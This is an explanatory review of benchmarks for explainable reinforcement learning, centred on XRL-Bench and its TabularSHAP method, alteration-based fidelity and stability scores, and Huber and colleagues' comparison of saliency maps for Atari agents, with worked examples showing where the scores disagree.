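# Benchmarks for comparing explainable reinforcement-learning methods: what they measure and how reliable the comparisons are

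## What is compared when explanation methods for reinforcement learning are compared?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Developers have used it to play Atari games, Go and StarCraft, control robots, and fine-tune chatbots. Most of these agents choose their actions with a neural network, and people can't tell why an agent made a particular choice by reading the numbers inside the network. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain these choices. An explanation method takes an agent and produces an account of its behaviour, such as a heat map, a decision tree, a video or a text. Researchers have published well over two hundred papers on such methods, so anyone who needs an explanation has to choose among many methods. Benchmarks are meant to help with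 that choice by running several methods on the same agents and scoring the results by the same rules.

### An agent that balances a pole

Cart Pole, a standard exercise, illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a short track, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. At each step the agent receives the state, which here consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and the rate at which the pole is tipping. The agent takes one of the two actions, the simulated world (the environment) moves on by a fraction of a second, and the agent collects a reward, usually one point for every step the pole stays up. An episode is one run, from the start until the pole falls or time runs out. The policy is the rule by which the agent turns a state into an action, or into a probability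 for each action.

A push made now affects whether the pole is still standing two seconds later, so the next point alone is a poor guide to what to do. Agents therefore learn to estimate totals. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The state value V(s) is the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The advantage is the difference between the two, which Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). (The full formulas also shrink distant rewards by a discount factor slightly below one.)

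Suppose the pole leans slightly to the right, and the agent's estimated future reward is 100 points if it pushes right and 96 if it pushes left. Its policy pushes right three times out of four. The state value is then 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 96 = 99, so the advantage is +1 for pushing right and −3 for pushing left. Of the Q-value of 100 for pushing right, 99 points reflect how good the situation is and only 1 reflects the choice of action.

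### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on a decision. The cart's input has four scores, and the pole's angle might get the highest. For an agent that plays from screen images, the scores form a saliency map, which is a heat map laid over the picture. A well-known method for Atari agents (Greydanus et al., 2018) blurs one patch of the screen after another and records how much the policy's output changes.

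A surrogate decision tree is fitted to imitate the agent. It uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the state to choose an action, and a person can follow every branch. However, as Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the tree only approximates the original policy, so the person understands the imitation rather than the agent itself. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a tree as the policy from the start.

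Reward decomposition splits the reward, and with it the Q-value, into named parts that add up to the whole. If the cart agent earned separate points for keeping the pole upright and for staying near the middle of the track, its Q-values could show that a push to the right helps the pole but worsens the cart's position. The designer has to define the parts before training starts, so the method doesn't work for an agent that somebody else has already trained.

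A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the state that would have led to a different action. For example, the agent would have pushed left if the pole had leaned two degrees less.

Video summaries show a viewer a few moments from many episodes. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir published in 2018, ranks states by the gap between their highest and lowest Q-values and favours moments that differ from those already in the summary. The state above has a gap of only 4, so HIGHLIGHTS would replace it with a state in which the wrong push makes the pole fall.

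Text explanations come either from templates written by a programmer or from a model that composes sentences freely, sometimes after training on explanations supplied by people.

Explanation methods for reinforcement learning suit different questions. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled the categories of three surveys and sorted the papers by what they explain. They counted 192 papers on whole policies, 105 on single actions, 17 on the learning process, 11 on the course of one episode and 3 on the agent's objective. A score designed for one of these targets often has no meaning for another. For example, one test involves hiding the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important and watching how the agent behaves. This test can't be applied to a video, which doesn't rank inputs. Another score measures how often an explanation picks the same action as the agent, which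 works for a decision tree but not for a heat map, because a heat map doesn't pick actions.

Rachum and colleagues suggest comparing different kinds of explanation through user studies with objective measures of success. This is probably the best common measure available, but it is not neutral. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a quiz on the agent's next action excludes any explanation that states the action. A quiz on which change to the state would alter the action has a similar flaw, because a counterfactual explanation often reveals the answer.

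### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark needs an environment, a trained agent, a set of explanation methods and a way of scoring them. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides all of these, along with recordings of each agent's play. Its environments include Cart Pole, where two agents can balance the pole equally well while relying on different inputs, so that a correct explanation of one is false of the other. Publishing the trained agent with the environment lets other researchers repeat a comparison, but a ranking obtained on that agent may not hold for another.

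The score may be after fidelity, stability or usefulness to a person.

Fidelity, which some sources call faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches what drives the agent. Nobody can look up what drives a neural network, so researchers usually use an alteration test. Cheng and colleagues describe the common form, in which researchers remove the features or moments that the explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops, then remove the ones it marks as unimportant and check that performance changes little. For a surrogate tree, fidelity usually means how closely the tree's choices agree with the agent's. These are different measurements, so a fidelity of 0.9 for a tree can't be compared with a fidelity of 0.9 for a heat map.

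Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Stability alone is weak evidence of a good explanation, because a method that always names the pole's angle is perfectly stable whatever the agent does. A faithful explanation may also have to change abruptly when the agent switches from pushing one way to pushing the other.

Usefulness concerns what people can do with an explanation, such as predict the agent's next action (success at this is called simulatability), find a fault, or work alongside the agent. Gyevnar and Towers stress that usefulness depends on the audience, since an explanation that helps a researcher debug an agent may not help a customer decide how far to trust it. They also warn that some quiz answers are easy to guess. A result therefore means little without a no-explanation baseline, the score people reach on the same task without an explanation.

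### Why a convincing explanation can be false

Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is true of the agent. For example, an agent balancing a pole on a cart might have learned to react only to the rate at which the pole tips. The explanation "it pushed right because the pole was leaning right" would sound sensible but be wrong. Watching the agent may not expose the error, because a pole that leans right is often tipping right as well. If an agent has instead picked up an odd habit from a flaw in the simulator, a true explanation of that habit would look like nonsense. Human raters would probably mark it down, even though this is when a developer most needs the explanation.

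Milani and colleagues warn that text explanations from a model trained on human examples can be "plausible but not valid", because people wrote those examples to justify actions as a person would. Trust in such explanations is unfounded. The same objection applies to testing explanations by whether they agree with experts. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, discuss an earlier study in which chess experts marked the important pieces in a set of puzzles and the researchers compared saliency maps with those marks. A good match shows that the map coincides with human reasoning, but not that the agent reasoned that way. Huber and colleagues also cite experiments in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones. The maps from some methods depended little on the weights,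 which means those maps cannot show what the network learned.

Xiong and colleagues therefore leave people out of the scoring, arguing that heavy reliance on human judgement rewards persuasiveness. This argument is sound for ratings but much weaker for tasks with a right answer, because a persuasive but false explanation should make people worse at predicting the agent. The distinction matters in practice, since *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) found no correlation between how well participants said they understood an explanation and how often they answered correctly.

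### What sequential decisions add

Many feature-attribution methods came from work on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Researchers applied them to reinforcement learning by treating the state as the input and the action as the label. The methods still run, but testers lack several things they can rely on with a classifier.

One problem is that there is no known correct answer to test against. A photograph of a cat is labelled "cat", so a tester can see when hiding part of the image turns a right answer into a wrong one. Nobody has labelled the right push for every state of the cart, and Towers and colleagues name this lack of correct input–output pairs as a special difficulty of the field. The tester can compare against the agent's original choice instead, but a change of action is hard to interpret. In the example above, switching from right to left loses four points out of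 a hundred. In another state the same switch would end the episode, but a score that only counts switches counts both the same.

Reward also arrives late, and Huber and colleagues note that an agent's decision may depend on rewards that nothing in the current state reveals. The cart agent might let the pole lean briefly to bring the cart back to the middle of the track, and a heat map of the current state cannot show that plan. Rachum and colleagues give a case in which a single decision is the wrong thing to explain. A music recommender with millions of songs performs well, except that it answers a tenth of all requests with *The Final Countdown*. The song is a fine choice on any one occasion, so only the repetition needs explaining.

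Comparisons also depend on which of the agent's outputs is measured, because Q-values combine the value of the state with the value of the action. Suppose a tester hides the cart's position and both Q-values in the example fall by 40, from 100 and 96 to 60 and 56. With the same action probabilities, the state value falls from 99 to 59, but the advantage of pushing right is still +1. The cart's position therefore appears very important if the tester measures the Q-value and irrelevant if the tester measures the advantage. Both results are correct, since the position affects how the agent rates its prospects but not its preference between the pushes. Huber and colleagues scored saliency maps separately for each quantity, and the methods they tested performed quite differently on the two.

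Reinforcement learning has no ready-made test set, so the tester has to draw states from the agent's own play. Consecutive states closely resemble each other, so the choice of states becomes part of the benchmark.

### How researchers have evaluated their methods

Before shared benchmarks, research groups mostly tested their own methods in their own ways. Milani and colleagues reviewed a representative sample of 49 papers and found user studies in 12. The test environments ranged from toy control problems and games to real healthcare data, which left little basis for comparing results across papers. Milani and colleagues also complained that some of the user studies showed only that people believed an explanation was useful.

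Milani and colleagues proposed two kinds of benchmark. A type-based benchmark compares explanations of one kind, such as decision trees, on common environments and metrics, if possible with a ground truth, meaning an independently known correct answer. In a simple environment like Cart Pole, for instance, the designers can ensure that a tree can express the best policy, and then check whether each method finds it. An objective-based benchmark compares explanations of any kind on a fixed task, using measures such as how well people can predict the agent's behavior. In their view, both kinds need human participants. XRL-Bench partly follows this proposal, since it compares explanations of one kind, feature attribution, but it scores them by computer alone.

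More recent surveys describe much the same practice. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, examined literature up to 2024 and counted 238 papers squarely within the field. Of these, 55 compared their explanations with those of another method from the field, and 55 ran a user study. Saulières does not report how many did both, so the number that did neither could be anywhere from 128 (54%) to 183 (77%). The share with user studies, 23%, is close to the 24% in the sample of Milani and colleagues. This is only weak evidence of stagnation, because the surveys selected papers differently and the later one includes many of the same years.

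Gyevnar and Towers report that researchers overwhelmingly prefer to measure fidelity and performance, and that when they do consult people, they tend to ask for opinions. Cheng and colleagues describe alteration tests and questionnaires, including one on Atari saliency videos that went to 31 students. They add a more practical check of whether retraining an agent with the help of an explanation improves its results.

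Saulières's count shows that the field as a whole does not rely mainly on user studies, though saliency research may. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) criticises saliency maps and similar methods for being evaluated only through user studies, and Huber and colleagues said in 2021 that evaluations in this area were mostly user studies. The 2026 paper is more persuasive in its criticism that standardised evaluation has concentrated on feature attribution and neglected matters such as a policy's robustness or the coordination of several agents. Saulières sorted 176 works under explanations of policies, 90 under single actions and only 13 under sequences of actions. Feature attribution falls under single actions, so the most developed scoring schemes apply to a minority of the methods.

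## What does XRL-Bench measure, and what did it find?

Xiong and colleagues at Fuxi AI Lab, a research group of the Chinese games company NetEase, released XRL-Bench, a benchmark for feature attribution, in 2024. It includes their own explanation method, TabularSHAP. On the four games where TabularSHAP was tested, it ranked first in seven of eight comparisons using the two fidelity scores that the lab devised, but in only one of eight using the two that it borrowed from earlier work.

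### Six games and seven methods

Each of the six games has one trained agent.

| Game | Recorded decisions | Possible actions | Numbers in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 125,228 | 2 | 4 |
| Lunar Lander | 219,392 | 4 | 8 |
| Flappy Bird | 129,248 | 2 | 12 |
| Dunk City Dynasty | 18,889 | 52 | 520 |
| Pong | 4,000 | 6 | 21,168 (image) |
| Breakout | 3,776 | 4 | 21,168 (image) |

Dunk City Dynasty is a commercial basketball game from NetEase. The agent receives 520 numbers describing the six players on the court and the general state of play. The other five environments are standard reinforcement-learning tasks. In Breakout and Pong the agent sees the screen, while in the other four environments, including Dunk City Dynasty, it receives a list of numbers with distinct meanings, which Xiong and colleagues call a tabular state.

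Five of the agents use deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate a Q-value for every action, and take the action with the highest value. The basketball agent uses an actor-critic design, in which one part of the network picks actions and another estimates how much reward to expect.

XRL-Bench compares seven methods on the tabular games. TabularLIME generates artificial states close to the real one and fits a simple model to the agent's responses. Perturbation saliency is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and SARFA refines it by trying to count only effects specific to the action being explained. Three methods use gradients, which measure how sharply the network's output responds to a tiny change in each input. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, DeepSHAP passes the output back through the layers of the network, and GradientSHAP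 combines Integrated Gradients with Shapley values. The seventh method, TabularSHAP, needs tabular states, as does TabularLIME, so only the other five are compared on images.

### How TabularSHAP works

TabularSHAP works from a record of the states an agent encountered while playing and the action it took in each, so it doesn't require access to the agent's internals. LightGBM fits an ensemble of decision trees to this record. The ensemble adds up the trees' scores for each action and predicts the action with the highest total. An algorithm called TreeSHAP then computes each feature's Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the ensemble's output over all orders in which the features can be added. Computing Shapley values is slow for most models, but TreeSHAP does it quickly by using the structure of the trees.

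The result explains a surrogate model, so it is only as good as the trees' imitation of the agent. Xiong and colleagues argue that tree ensembles often imitate well on tabular data. This is plausible, but they don't report how often their trees choose the same action as the agent.

The percentage of actions on which a model matches the agent wouldn't be enough to show that it had learned the agent's behavior. The Flappy Bird agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, so a model that always predicts "do nothing" would match it 91% of the time without having learned when to flap. In an extreme case from *ReShap* (2026), which builds simple policies from SHAP scores, one agent's recording of Ms. Pac-Man contained only one action, and the SHAP scores were negligible. *ReShap* also compares how well the simple policies play with how well the original agents play, which XRL-Bench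 doesn't do for its trees.

The recording also lacks the agent's Q-values, so the trees can learn which push the agent chose in a given state but not how many points it predicted it would earn.

### The five scores

All four fidelity scores are alteration tests. Two of them hide features by setting them to zero:

- AIM (accuracy on important features masked) is the share of states in which the agent still picks the same action after the tester hides the K features that the explanation ranks highest. Lower is better.
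- AUM (accuracy on unimportant features masked) is the same share after the tester hides the K lowest-ranked features. Higher is better.

The other two add a little random noise to the features. With f for the model's output, x for the original state and x′ for the disturbed one:

- PGI (prediction gap on important features) = the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| when the noise falls on the K highest-ranked features. Higher is better.
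- PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) = the same average when the noise falls on the K lowest-ranked features. Lower is better.

Xiong and colleagues compute each score for every K and report the area under the resulting curve, which amounts to an average over K. (On images they use only every tenth K to save time.)

An invented cart agent shows how the scores can part ways. Suppose its Q-values follow two simple formulas:

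Q(right) = 100 − 10 × position + 2 × angle + tipping rate

Q(left) = 100 − 10 × position − 2 × angle − tipping rate

A cart far to the right of the middle is worse off whichever way the agent pushes, so position lowers both values equally. If the position is 2, the angle is 1, the tipping rate is −1 and the cart's speed, which this agent ignores, is 1, then Q(right) is 81 and Q(left) is 79, so the agent pushes right.

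Explanation A ranks the features as angle, tipping rate, speed, position. Explanation B ranks them as position, angle, tipping rate, speed. In this example, K = 1 and the noise shifts the chosen feature by one unit.

| | AIM (lower is better) | AUM (higher is better) | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Explanation B | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

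Hiding the angle changes the values to 79 and 81, so the agent switches to the left and A gets a perfect AIM. Hiding the position raises both values by 20 and doesn't change the choice, so B gets the worst possible AIM. The result reverses under noise, because one unit of position moves Q(right) by 10, compared with 2 for one unit of angle. Both explanations are right, A about what decides the push and B about what determines the expected reward.

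The fifth score measures stability. Relative input stability (RIS) compares the explanation e of a state x with the explanation e′ of a slightly altered state x′:

RIS = the maximum over nearby x′ of ‖(e − e′) / e‖ ÷ max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε)

The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower values are better. Suppose the pole's angle grows by 10%, no other input changes, and the explanation's score for the angle rises from 4 to 5. That is a 25% change in the explanation for a 10% change in the input, a ratio of 2.5. If the score for position also rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the change is too small to notice, but the score has doubled, so the ratio jumps to about 10.3. RIS can therefore penalize a method for correctly giving irrelevant features scores close to zero.

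### Results for fidelity, stability and speed

TabularSHAP had the best AIM in all four tabular games and the best AUM in three. In the fourth, Flappy Bird, SARFA's AUM was slightly better (0.573 against 0.566). Some of TabularSHAP's leads were large, such as in Cart Pole, where its AIM was 0.134 and the next best method, Integrated Gradients, had 0.260. In Dunk City Dynasty, its AIM lead over TabularLIME was negligible (0.214 against 0.215).

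TabularLIME did best under noise, ranking first on both PGI and PGU in Dunk City Dynasty and Lunar Lander. Gradient methods ranked first in three of the remaining four comparisons, and TabularSHAP in one.

XRL-Bench includes no random explanation for comparison, but its scores allow a rough substitute. If a method ranked the features at random, its "important" and "unimportant" features would be interchangeable, and AIM and AUM would be about equal. A useful method should have an AUM well above its AIM. SARFA's AUM is below its AIM in Lunar Lander (AIM 0.388, AUM 0.363), Cart Pole (0.602, 0.558) and Flappy Bird (0.593, 0.573), so by this measure it did no better than chance in three of the four games. In Flappy Bird the same is true of every method except TabularSHAP. Xiong and colleagues draw that conclusion too, although they mistakenly write that AUM is above AIM for the six other methods,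 when their table shows the reverse.

XRL-Bench concludes that, on images, gradient methods clearly beat methods based on altering the input. The Breakout results support this, with an AIM of 0.162 and an AUM of 0.630 for DeepSHAP, against 0.253 and 0.270 for SARFA. The Pong results do not. All five methods had an AUM between 0.148 and 0.169 in Pong, close to the 17% match expected from choosing among the six actions at random. Blacking out pixels seems to have ruined the agent's play regardless of which pixels were chosen, so the test can hardly separate good maps from bad ones. SARFA and perturbation saliency also had a higher PGI in Pong than DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients.

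Xiong and colleagues ranked DeepSHAP as the most stable method, followed by Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. DeepSHAP had the lowest RIS in Lunar Lander, Flappy Bird and Pong. Integrated Gradients had the lowest in Cart Pole and Breakout, and TabularSHAP had the lowest in Dunk City Dynasty. GradientSHAP's third place is harder to defend because it was the least stable of the five methods in both image games.

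The clearest result is the difference in speed. In Lunar Lander, every method needed less than 0.15 seconds per explanation on a desktop computer. With the 520 inputs of Dunk City Dynasty, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds, while GradientSHAP and TabularLIME took around 10 seconds. Explaining all 18,889 recorded basketball decisions would take about a minute with TabularSHAP and more than two days with either of the other two, though TabularSHAP also requires training its trees once beforehand. Løver and colleagues had earlier found LIME too slow for real-time use, according to Saulières.

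### The bug in Naraka: Bladepoint

Xiong and colleagues also describe how engineers used TabularSHAP on another NetEase title, the combat game *Naraka: Bladepoint*. Expert players follow a basic attack directly with a special move called ShengLong, but the computer-controlled fighters kept attacking twice before using it.

The engineers first looked at what led the agent to use ShengLong in general. The strongest factors were sensible, such as whether the move was available and whether the opponent was on the ground, so the policy seemed sound overall. They then took one faulty sequence, with basic attacks at steps 10 and 11 and ShengLong at step 12, and asked why the agent hadn't used ShengLong at step 11. In the explanation, the main factor against the move was an input that marked it as unavailable. That input was wrong because a programming error kept the game from registering that the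 fighter was still standing on the ground after an attack. After the engineers corrected the error, the agents learned the expert sequence.

An explanation helped the engineers find a real fault in a commercial product, but this is little evidence of how TabularSHAP compares with the other six methods, because the engineers didn't try those on the same fault. A simpler check might have been enough for someone who already suspected the availability flag, since printing its value at step 11 would have shown the zero. The explanation was useful because it picked this flag out of many inputs.

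### Do the fidelity scores agree?

If AIM and PGI both measure fidelity, they should rank the methods in roughly the same order. Spearman's rank correlation, a standard way to check this, is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The calculation below uses the numbers that Xiong and colleagues published for Cart Pole.

| Method | AIM | Rank | PGI | Rank | Squared difference |
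|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 1 | 0.452 | 6 | 25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.260 | 2 | 0.654 | 2 | 0 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 3 | 0.655 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 4 | 0.651 | 3 | 1 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.556 | 5 | 0.411 | 7 | 4 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 6 | 0.503 | 5 | 1 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 7 | 0.646 | 4 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 44. For n methods the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 264/336 = 0.21. The same calculation for other games and other pairs of scores gives this picture (with the usual correction for ties):

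| Game | AIM and PGI | AUM and PGU | AIM and AUM | PGI and PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Cart Pole | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Flappy Bird | 0.21 | −0.34 | −0.05 | 0.82 |

AIM and PGI barely agree in any game, although both concern the features that an explanation identifies as important. With only seven methods, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would be at least 0.4 or so in either direction more than a third of the time, so the exact values don't mean much. The contrast between columns is more informative. PGI and PGU agree closely in every game, and AIM and AUM agree closely in Lunar Lander and Cart Pole. In those two games, a method's rank therefore depends mostly on whether the tester hides features or adds noise to them.

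TabularSHAP accounts for much of the conflict in these two games. Without it, the correlation between AIM and PGI rises from 0.21 to 0.71 in Cart Pole and from 0.38 to 0.58 in Lunar Lander. In Cart Pole, TabularSHAP has the best AIM and AUM of all seven methods, but oddly, adding noise to the features it labels unimportant changes the agent's output more than adding noise to those it labels important (0.522 against 0.452).

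Explanation A in the invented example has this same pattern, and the cause may be the same. AIM and AUM depend only on which action the agent picks. PGI and PGU depend on the size of a numerical output, and in Lunar Lander they reach about 5 or 6. A probability can't change by more than 1, so for the DQN agents these scores most likely measure changes in Q-values. TabularSHAP learns from recorded actions and has no access to Q-values. It could identify every input that determines which way the agent pushes and still miss one, such as the cart's position, that changes the expected reward of both pushes equally.

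This explains only part of the table. In Flappy Bird, TabularSHAP does well on all four scores, and removing it lowers the correlation between AIM and PGI to 0.03. In Dunk City Dynasty, the correlation is near zero with or without TabularSHAP, because SARFA and perturbation saliency have the lowest scores on AIM but score just below the top method on PGI. The published numbers are not enough to determine why.

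Xiong and colleagues have a different explanation for TabularSHAP's average results under noise. They argue that disturbance scores lack a solid theoretical basis and are imprecise, because noise of different sizes and directions can have very different effects near the complicated decision boundaries of a large network. They may be right about the theory. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) give a related warning in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that PGI and PGU may favour particular explanation methods, because many methods work by disturbing inputs and watching the output. TabularLIME works this way, and it won four of the eight comparisons under noise.

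But imprecision doesn't explain the disagreement well. If PGI and PGU were mostly random error, they wouldn't agree with each other as well as they do. Some agreement is expected because both scores use the same ranking of features, but AIM and AUM also share a ranking and agree less well in two of the four games. A consistent bias would fit the numbers better. The objection would also apply to AIM and AUM, because setting a feature to zero disturbs the input too, and usually by more. In Cart Pole, zeros describe a cart at rest in the middle of the track with a perfectly upright pole, so setting the angle to zero gives the agent a reading for an upright pole instead of just hiding the angle.

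Faithfulness scores also disagree outside reinforcement learning. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examined three established scores. Comprehensiveness measures the drop in a model's confidence when the important features are deleted, similar to what AIM does for actions. Sufficiency measures the drop when only the important features are kept, similar to AUM. Infidelity measures how well an explanation's numbers predict the change in output when the input changes. They showed that any two of these scores can rank explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Before a score can test an explanation, somebody has to decide what the explanation is supposed to show about the model, and that decision depends on the use.

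On this view, the choice between AIM and PGI depends on what the user wants explained. The engineers at NetEase wanted to know why a fighter chose one attack over another. A score based on the chosen action suits that purpose better, which counts in TabularSHAP's favour. For a developer who wants to know why an agent's estimate of future reward is so low, the Cart Pole results are a reason to use a gradient method instead.

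### Choices that favour some methods

The way XRL-Bench handles signed scores probably also affects the ranking of methods. Some methods give positive scores to features that favor the chosen action and negative scores to features that count against it. Xiong and colleagues weren't sure whether a large negative score should count as important, so they computed every result twice, ordering features once by absolute size and once by signed value, and reported the better result. SARFA and perturbation saliency produce only positive scores, which give the same order either way, so only the other five methods could benefit from this choice.

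The signed definition can also give a good AUM to an explanation that ranks an important feature last. In the invented example, the pole is tipping slightly to the left, which counts against pushing right. The tipping rate is the second most important feature by absolute size but the least important by signed value. If the tester hides it, the Q-values move from 81 and 79 to 82 and 78, and the agent prefers the right push even more strongly. Because the agent's choice doesn't change, the explanation gets a perfect score for calling the tipping rate unimportant, although it clearly matters. Xiong and colleagues don't show which definition they used for which number, so the size of this effect is unknown. They could resolve this by publishing both sets of results.

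The lab that built XRL-Bench also developed TabularSHAP, one of the methods it compares. This is common in machine learning and doesn't prove bias, but the lab also chose the games, trained the agents, devised AIM and AUM, and decided how to treat negative scores. TabularSHAP did much better on AIM and AUM than on PGI and PGU. An outside group would have to repeat the comparison with new agents to find out how much of TabularSHAP's lead remains. The published tables also give no error bars, so a reader can't tell which of the smaller gaps would persist on a new recording.

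XRL-Bench appears to score TabularSHAP's explanations on the original agent rather than on TabularSHAP's own trees. Scoring them on the trees would give the method an unfair advantage, because its explanations describe those trees exactly. In the example code from Fuxi AI Lab, the explainer receives the recorded states and actions, and the evaluator receives the environment, states, actions and importance scores, but not the trees. The paper also defines f in PGI as "the underlying model". If the scores do come from the original agent, TabularSHAP's low AIM is indirect evidence that its trees rely on many of the same features as the agent, at least when the agent chooses an action.

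### What others have done with XRL-Bench

Later papers cite XRL-Bench more often than they use it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (2024) discusses the benchmark's criteria of fidelity and stability, and Saulières lists TabularSHAP among the methods based on SHAP. The leaderboards that Fuxi AI Lab published with the code contain only the original methods, with the same numbers as the paper. No other group seems to have published a replication or an extension.

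Researchers have also tested new methods outside XRL-Bench. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) introduced VisionMask, which trains a separate network to draw saliency maps for an agent. They compared it with five other methods, including SARFA and the method of Greydanus and colleagues, in six environments such as Super Mario Bros, Seaquest and a driving simulator. None of the six is in XRL-Bench. Their measures of faithfulness, robustness and sparseness (how few features get a high score) also differ from the five scores above, so VisionMask would have to be run again to place it in the XRL-Bench ranking.

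General research on explanations has had more success with a shared test. *OpenXAI* (2022) is a collection of datasets, methods, scores and leaderboards, which Xiong and colleagues cite in their discussion of fidelity. Rawal and colleagues used its explanations and competing scores in their experiments. In reinforcement learning, Gyevnar and Towers still listed the lack of standardised benchmarks as a limitation in January 2025, a year after XRL-Bench appeared. By August 2026, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues had cited XRL-Bench as their example of testing by fidelity in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, and proposed judging explanations by whether they help someone repair a broken agent.

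## Do scores based on altering the input rank methods consistently?

In XRL-Bench, a method's rank depended heavily on whether the tester hid features or added noise to them. Huber and colleagues found a similar problem in 2021 when they compared five saliency methods on agents that play Atari games. They concluded only that no method suits every situation, but filling the hidden pixels with random noise instead of black largely reversed the ranking in five of eight comparisons.

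### Five ways to draw the map

Huber and colleagues trained one DQN agent for each of four games. DQN agents play Breakout and Space Invaders very well, and Frostbite and Pac-Man badly. All five saliency methods alter parts of the screen and measure how the agent's output changes, so they don't need access to the network's internals. In the formulas below, I is the original screen, I′ is the altered screen, q is the Q-value of the action the agent chose on the original screen, and S is the importance of a pixel.

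Occlusion Sensitivity slides a small patch of one colour across the screen and records how far the Q-value falls:

S = q(I) − q(I′)

Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. It blurs a small circle and adds up the squared changes in the network's outputs for all actions, which I'll write as the list π:

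S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

RISE covers the screen with N random masks. Each mask M leaves any given area visible with probability p, and ⊙ means that the mask multiplies the screen pixel by pixel:

S = (1 / (p × N)) × the sum over all masks of q(I ⊙ M) × M(pixel)

A pixel's importance is therefore roughly the average Q-value over the masks that left it visible.

SARFA first converts the outputs into probabilities with the softmax function. It then combines Δp, the fall in the chosen action's probability, with K, which is high when the balance among the other actions stays the same:

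S = 2 × K × Δp / (K + Δp)

Puri and colleagues, who devised SARFA, set K = 1 / (1 + D), where D measures how much the relative probabilities of the other actions changed. Huber and colleagues print K = D. This is probably an error, because an input change that affected only the chosen action would then get a score of zero.

LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels, blacks out different combinations of patches, and fits a simple model that predicts the agent's output from the patches still visible. This model's weights are the importance scores. Huber and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the screen, bringing the total to seven variants.

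These formulas can give very different scores for the same screen. Suppose a Pac-Man agent's Q-values are 5 for left, 4 for right and 3 for up, so it goes left. Hiding the points display lowers all three values by 2. Hiding the dots to the agent's left lowers only the value of going left.

| Hidden object | Q-values afterwards | Occlusion Sensitivity | Noise Sensitivity | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
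| Points display | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Dots on the left | 3, 4, 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |

Occlusion Sensitivity rates the two objects equally, Noise Sensitivity ranks the points display first, and SARFA gives the display no importance. SARFA must do this because softmax depends only on the differences between Q-values, which haven't changed. The real maps are consistent with this. Huber and colleagues never saw a SARFA map that marked the in-game score, although the other methods' maps regularly did.

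### Does the map depend on what the agent learned?

Before interpreting any fidelity scores, Huber and colleagues applied Adebayo's parameter-randomisation check to the Atari agents. They randomised the weights one layer after another, starting from the output layer, and after each step measured how closely the new map resembled the original.

Most methods passed. The main exception was Noise Sensitivity, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though this layer has the most direct influence on the choice of action. Huber and colleagues tested two changes separately to find the cause. Replacing the blur with black circles hardly helped. Replacing the formula with the one from Occlusion Sensitivity, which considers only the chosen action, made the maps far more dependent on the output layer, so the weakness came from adding up changes across all actions.

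LIME did poorly on one of the three similarity measures, the one that compares the edges in two maps. Huber and colleagues think this result is misleading. LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so the borders between patches show up as sharp edges whatever the network has learned.

Passing the check is weak evidence, though, because a method that drew a new random map every time would pass easily. The check can rule out methods but can't rank those that pass.

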